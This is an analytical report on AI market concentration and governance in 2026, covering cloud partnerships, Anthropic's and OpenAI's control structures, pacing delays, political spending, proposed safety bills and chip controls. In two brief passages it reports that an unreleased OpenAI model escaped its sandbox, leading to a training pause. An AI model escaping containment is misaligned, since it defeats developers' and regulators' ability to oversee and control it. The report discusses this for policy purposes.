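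Merger law is poorly suited to these partnerships. It applies when one company gains enough influence over another, usually through shares or votes, but a cloud company can have considerable power over a developer simply by supplying its chips. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, just below the 15% at which the CMA's guidance says it may examine a shareholding, but the cap doesn't reduce Anthropic's need for Google's chips.

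Authorities found clearer problems in the ordinary cloud market. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud services, and that fees and technical barriers discouraged customers from leaving. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to treat their cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest digital platforms.

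A court ruling about search may help AI developers more than any of the partnership reviews. In September 2025, an American judge who had found that Google illegally protected its search monopoly barred it from signing exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app. Google can still pay phone makers to include Gemini, but not to exclude ChatGPT or Claude. The judge also let Google keep its Chrome browser, where it can still promote Gemini.

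### Remedies and their drawbacks

Korinek and Vipra discuss many possible remedies, most of which carry a real cost.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make large companies share training data | Leaders gain from data that others cannot get | Privacy laws restrict sharing personal data |
| Set common technical standards | Customers find it hard to switch | Standards can hold back features they don't cover |
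| Publish research and support open-weight models | Leaders use better models to extend their lead | Nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release |
| Review partnerships and mass hirings in advance | Large firms can absorb competitors without a formal merger | Officials can't easily tell which start-ups would have become serious competitors |
| Limit exclusive cloud contracts | A supplier can cut off or overcharge a developer | Suppliers may not build specialised sites without a guaranteed customer |
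| Require access on equal terms | A company can favour its own products | Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a customer |

These goals can conflict over equal access. In the United States, an electricity company generally has to offer similar customers the same terms, and Korinek and Vipra suggest that AI models may one day need similar rules. But Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity, because criminals could use the models to attack computers. A regulator would need to understand the model well enough to judge whether a refusal protected the public or only the developer's own products.

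Competition can also be dangerous if it leads developers to cut corners on safety. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. That would reduce the safety risk but give the remaining developers more power, so it would make sense only if someone could hold them to account.

Most of these remedies would make it easier to copy a leading developer or to leave one, but would do much less to lower the cost of becoming one. A government could lower that cost more directly by paying for compute that universities and smaller companies can use. But to match Anthropic's research alone, it would have to spend about $13 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, and more as the leaders raised their budgets.

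## Who decides inside the companies

A company that sells shares usually gives up some control. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, and anyone with more than half the votes can replace the board. Frontier developers and their parent companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders, but a few founders, trustees or charity directors still choose most of the companies' board members.

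### How founders sell shares and keep the votes

The usual method is to give the founders' shares extra votes, often ten each. If founders own a fraction s of all the shares, and everyone else has one vote per share:

founders' part of the vote = 10s / (1 + 9s)

If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders have a majority of the votes as long as they own more than 1/11, or about 9%, of the shares. Suppose they own 100 million of a company's 1 billion shares, which gives them 52.6% of the votes. If the company sells 300 million new one-vote shares to pay for data centres, the founders fall to 45.5% and lose their majority. If the new shares have no votes, the founders stay at 52.6%.

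A company can also create one special share that has a fixed percentage of the votes, however many other shares the company issues. Or it can give an outside body, such as a trust or a charity, the right to appoint directors.

Shares with unequal votes have become common. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter show that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (cited in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

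### Anthropic's five classes of share

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the stock-market listing that Anthropic (2026) completed on 20 November. They paid $93.5 billion and got almost no say in running the company. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
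| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the issue price, and together the seven own roughly 10% of the company, judging from Lichtenberg's figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without extra votes they would have had limited influence after the listing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company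 but still 50.1% of the general vote.

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in exchange for non-voting Class N shares. If they sell these shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares become voting Class A shares, but the buyer joins a group that can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the trust considered too dangerous, those four could outvote the other directors and dismiss him. It is less clear whether the trust could stop the release directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier,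 a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision even to the board.

The founders' special share lets them win ordinary shareholder votes and fill the other three board seats, but not remove the trust's four directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), had found no such power in the pre-listing charter. Under that charter, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Either the listing weakened the trust, or the power to overrule it was already in the trust agreement, which is not public.

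The trust also has to fill its seats to have a majority. In early October one of its four board seats was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the trust is meant to judge whether a model is safe, it will have to rely on technical advice, much of it from Anthropic's own staff.

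Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to the prospectus. They gain influence only if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share. That share's votes are then split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a proposal with 70% support among Class A votes gets 70% of the total.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the company that holds it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its trustees would gain power as the founders left.

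Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This gives them a legal reason to turn down profit, but little protection to the public, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

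### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it, but can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker. Selling more shares to Amazon or Nvidia reduces the foundation's percentage but does not affect that right.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI set out this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, so on paper it is clearer than anything Frazier had found at Anthropic. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

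Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are meant to be more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there.

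OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff and investors. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed for his return. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety.

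### Founders' votes at SpaceX, Google and Meta

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and therefore its Grok models, mostly through shares with extra votes. Before SpaceX bought xAI, he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes, according to the company's filings with the US Federal Communications Commission. Later share issues have changed those numbers. SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation with power over him.

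Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also have ten-vote shares, though neither is chief executive. In 2014 Google created a class of non-voting shares, which lets it issue stock without reducing their share of the votes. They need that protection more than Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. If Page and Brin have 52% of the votes, they would fall to half if new shares increased the total number of votes by 4%. Zuckerberg's 61% would fall to half only if the total grew by 22%. In October Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to a KSL headline. A sale of that size would probably leave him with a comfortable majority.

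The figures for Google and Meta below come from their filings for shareholder meetings in 2025.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders three | Founders: 50.1% on general matters | About 10% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | All board appointments | 26% |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 79% before the xAI deal | About 42% |
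| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin | About 52% | About 12% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. It spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Google's management can therefore overrule the people who build Gemini.

### Arguments for and against leaders whom shareholders can't remove

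Supporters of these structures argue that ordinary shareholders might dismiss a chief executive who delayed a profitable model, while founders or trustees with secure control can accept the loss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not.

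Investors have generally done well when founders hold secure control. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders' extra votes may not have caused the success, since founders of promising companies can most easily demand them, and stock returns don't measure safety.

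The main objection is that leaders can use their freedom for anything. Meta has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020 on its division for virtual reality and smart glasses. Its share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022, but outside shareholders could not remove Zuckerberg. He later cut costs and the shares recovered, but investors had to wait for him to change his mind.

Leaders can also change their minds about safety, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 when the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Frazier described the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which might protect the mission or make the trustees less willing to oppose the founders.

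### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the commitments dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

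Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment, which means getting it to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

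He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run in January can start with better methods and make up some of the lost time.

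Both assessments could be right. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic's business a lot but make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait matters more than the training delay if Anthropic repeats it for every model. Lifland estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

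Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work the training delay stopped. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and been moving to the next stage anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. Investors may have thought the delay would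 cost little, or that it made a damaging accident less likely.

In October, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that did not apply to the whole industry. The delay went a little further than that reading allowed. He still objects to the company's broader strategy of leading the field and setting an example on safety, because staying in the lead also pushes its rivals to go faster.

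OpenAI took a similar step first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI was responding to a failure, whereas Anthropic describes its delay as a precaution. Neither case shows what a developer would do if it had to stop for a year while its rivals continued.

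### Whether compute contracts leave room to slow down

Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027 average about $8 billion every six weeks. A delay does not waste all of that money, because chips reserved for pretraining can serve customers or run smaller experiments. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, most of the freed chips went to other models.

Anthropic can also afford to wait, because it could pay its bills for a year even if it sold nothing. A year of compute commitments, plus other costs at the third-quarter rate, comes to about $100 billion. The company could already draw on $146.6 billion, and the sales figures from Anthropic (2026) imply that the listing added another $91.6 billion before fees.

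Anthropic would find it much harder to afford a slowdown of several years. Its present sales would not cover its commitments to 2030, so it needs better models to bring in more customers. Its suppliers also give it a financial reason to grow, because Google ties part of its financing to Anthropic's revenue and Amazon ties part to Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic's founders are protected from shareholders, but they still have to satisfy the companies that supply their chips.

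Google and Meta could slow their AI research for longer than OpenAI could, because advertising would still bring in money. The money OpenAI raised in November was less than one quarter's loss. In September, Altman acknowledged that a shift towards safety would have a cost but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

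Altman was responding to Amodei's first call for the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Musk and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, backed the call on the same day. Their support did not commit them to delaying anything. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 staff at the leading developers wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all the companies together.

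## What developers and governments can make each other do

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government's help because it can do things that no company can do alone. It can make every American developer follow the same rule, refuse to buy from one of them, or stop chips from leaving the country. Developers can also put pressure on the government, and in 2026 they spent record amounts doing so.

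### Lobbying, contracts and economic weight

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item from digi.no citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in the first half of the year OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. Google spent around $6.5 million over the same period, more than the two combined.

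These lobbying sums are tiny for such companies. The four biggest data-centre builders spent about $95 million an hour on capex in the third quarter, so $7.5 million would have covered about five minutes of that spending. A far smaller company could afford to lobby on this scale, so huge wealth gives a developer less of an advantage in lobbying than in buying chips.

Companies can also offer lawmakers expertise. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and many congressional offices have nobody who can judge the technical wording. A company that gives an office a finished draft can save it months of work and choose the bill's definitions, as Anthropic tried to do in the autumn.

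Developers also gain access to the government by selling to it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now takes in about that much in a day, so the money matters less than the relationship. Officials who use a model every week get to know its developer, and people move between government and the companies. *Fortune* reported in November that OpenAI had hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

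A government may also avoid slowing AI development without anyone asking it to. In 2025 American private investment outside information technology shrank slightly, so a president who slowed AI construction would have risked a visible drop in growth. Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, fears that the industry will become too big to fail and demand a bailout when the boom ends. The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion makes that plausible. But it is hard to show that economic dependence has determined any particular policy, because the Trump administration also wants to stay ahead of China and has received large donations from the industry.

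### Two election networks

A super PAC is an American political committee that may legally raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Most of the election spending came from two rival networks.

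| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a developer | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Known gifts | $25m from Brockman and his wife, and $25m each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $1m from Amodei, and millions from Anthropic to an associated non-profit |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |

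Filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) show that the donations to Leading the Future are personal, so the committee is linked to OpenAI but is not OpenAI's own. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. That condition has limits, because a group whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

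*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's opening funds at about $100 million, while Brookings puts them at $140 million. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. Employees of the leading AI companies have set up a much smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to support stricter oversight.

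### What the money bought in November

AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York City congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million on his side. Sledge, who puts the total for this race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, found that it accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

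Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the attacks on Bores made AI a much bigger issue in the primary than it would otherwise have been.

The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their records in the closest races were poor, though there were too few of these races to prove much.

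| Race | Candidate | Backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee | $4.8m | Lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $0.59m | Lost |
| Florida, 25th House district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $0.26m | Won |
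| Florida, 25th House district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $0.86m | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $0.27m | Won |

In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by more than four points.

A committee can claim an excellent record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that the AI networks copied. Fairshake's side won 91% of its races overall, including all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where the money could have changed the result. White's earlier *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side backed by the two industries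 had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of that money came from crypto, so the count is weaker evidence about the effect of AI money.

Election results may be the wrong measure of a committee's influence, though. A committee with $100 million can influence a lawmaker without spending anything on their race, if the lawmaker votes differently to avoid becoming a target. Nobody can count such votes. The threat depends on the committee's reputation for winning, which the November results damaged, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported the same month that AI leaders were becoming a political liability. Democrats then won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow,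 2026) attributes the win partly to anger over data centres.

In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Chenoweth (2026) found that committees on both sides of the debate were also spending on state elections. State races are usually cheaper than federal ones, and the first American laws on frontier AI came from California and New York.

### Do fights over data centres miss the point?

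Voters who dislike the industry's influence have mostly responded by opposing local data centres. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call this a good start but think opposition should go further. They argue that AI companies want to capture the value of whole industries, such as software, law and medicine. That value is so much larger than even three quarters of a trillion dollars of construction that the companies can tolerate losing many local fights. Schneier and Sanders also argue that the companies would rather debate land and water than how their products replace teachers or doctors.

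Schneier and Sanders also doubt that local opposition to data centres stops the projects that matter. Opponents do best against speculative early proposals, many of which would never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forced a settlement and began building. Schneier and Sanders want campaigners to press instead for state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computation, public funding of elections and AI systems under public control.

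Karpf had already answered a similar argument from the journalist David Wallace-Wells. Karpf agrees that land use is a poor match for people's worries about AI, and doesn't count data centres' energy use among his top ten concerns. But he thinks ordinary people can still get results through local politics, because a town council may listen when Congress won't. He compares this to how victims of fake pornography often get a website to remove it faster by claiming copyright than by complaining of harassment, because websites have procedures for copyright claims.

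Karpf argues that local fights slow construction, and that the delays make AI's future look less certain, which makes investors nervous and leads the financial bubble to burst. He expects AI executives to have much less political power after a crash.

Events in the autumn of 2026 support the first part of his case better than the last. OpenAI announced its new promises on electricity and secrecy two days after voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot. It says it was already preparing those promises, but local pressure had at least made them worth offering. The effect of a crash is much more doubtful, because hyperscalers with spare cash could buy up the cheap chips and own even more of the world's compute. Schneier and Sanders's remedies target concentrated wealth more directly. The ones that states can adopt look the most practical, because Karpf thinks state politicians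 might also listen but expects nothing useful from Congress.

### The argument over regulatory capture

Some developers now ask for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to control the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. On the same day, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report.

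David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Axios, 2026). Sacks had argued in September that safety was the developers' responsibility and that public fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

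People who want stricter rules share the suspicion. Noah supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026). Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei proposed slowing it (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI and Anthropic are basically on the same side, since both profit from the idea that AI is so powerful that controlling it matters more than anything else.

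Whether a safety law protects the leading developers from competition depends on its design. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales, while a newcomer with sales of $200 million would spend half of its revenue. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers or by charging companies according to their size.

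The effect of a compulsory wait on competition depends on which developers it covers. Suppose developer A is 90 days ahead of developer B, and the law imposes a 75-day wait. If both have to wait, A keeps its lead. If the law covers only the most capable model, A waits while B makes up most of the gap. A leader that wanted to protect its position would therefore want the rule to cover everybody, but so would a safety campaigner who didn't want B to race ahead. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge why someone supports such a rule.

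The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is better evidence than an essay because it contained legal wording. *Politico* published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

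Six weeks later Amodei took a tougher position, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed. Amodei also wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect a developer from being sued for carelessness. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for any override of state law to be "surgical".

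The November outline is harder to describe as regulatory capture than the October bill, because it would let outsiders into Anthropic's offices, let officials stop its training runs, and leave it exposed to lawsuits. But Amodei called it an early outline, and the details that decide who benefits, such as which models are covered and who pays, will appear only in a bill.

### Three proposals to block dangerous models

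Members of Congress have written their own proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what the government could stop and how easily it could do so.

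| Proposal | What the government could block | Main feature or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models found to be dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Any advanced model that lacks approval | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set pace | Government evaluators inside companies; most measures would take 18 months to start |
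| Anthropic's leaked bill, for comparison | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | The government has to convince a court |

The powers a law gives officials may matter less than what happens when those officials are slow or unsure. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release a model until somebody approves it, so delay hurts the developer. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the model would stay on sale until the government won its case. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so a six-month court case could end after the company had already replaced the model in dispute.

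Controlling releases also leaves a gap, because developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August was unreleased, so a rule that began at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would address this by putting government evaluators inside the companies, and it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would be eight times as high by then.

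The SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer. Support from both parties will matter because, although Democrats will control the next Congress, overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The White House has taken some steps without a law. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates something similar to Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators.

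### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026, the US government used existing law to punish a developer. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of military systems, including those that contractors build.

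The government had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the courts split over them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the rulings concern different laws, Anthropic could win the free speech case and still be subject to the other designation.

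The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A commander could reasonably object to a supplier being able to change or switch off a system during a battle. But every developer that updates its models or sets rules for their use has a similar ability. If other courts follow this reasoning, the government could put the same pressure on OpenAI or Google whenever either refused a military use.

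Losing a $200 million contract would hardly hurt Anthropic. The greater danger is that Pentagon suppliers might stop using Claude as a precaution. But Anthropic's revenue grew in every quarter of 2026, so the designation did not come close to crippling it. A smaller developer that relied on defence contractors might have had to give in.

Anthropic's refusal also had a limited effect on the Pentagon, which had signed similar contracts with three other developers. A developer's ethical limits constrain a government only when the government can't get an equally good model elsewhere. If high costs left just one or two developers, a refusal would have more effect, and the government would have a stronger reason to force the developer to agree.

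### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The American government's power over Chinese developers comes mainly from chips. Its export rules at first controlled where chips went. A Chinese developer could get round them without smuggling by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country and using them over the internet.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*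 (2026).

Customs checks won't be enough to enforce the rule. Data centre owners also have to find out who is behind each customer, and a Chinese company could rent through a local subsidiary or spread its work over many small providers. If it rented 2,000 chips from each of ten firms, each firm might not notice anything significant. But training one large model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, so the rule would still raise the company's costs.

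The rule also affects American customers, because if Chinese open-weight models arrive later, American developers can spend longer charging high prices for abilities that nobody else offers. Amodei wants even tighter controls, and says this is because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz lists three chip-control bills he supports, one of which is part of the annual defence bill. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition. That isn't evidence against Amodei's security argument, but it is a good reason for officials to check the argument themselves.

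### Why data centres are easier to find than software

Governments regulate chips and data centres partly because they can see them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why compute is a practical thing to control:

- Large sites are easy to detect, because they use a great deal of electricity and give off a great deal of heat.
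- An owner can keep people from using a chip, whereas anyone can copy an idea or a file.
- Officials can count chips and know roughly how fast they are.
- Only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them.

Epoch AI's study of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia showed that large data centres can be studied by satellite. A company building a site that size in the United States needs permits and a grid connection, so officials learn about it years before it opens.

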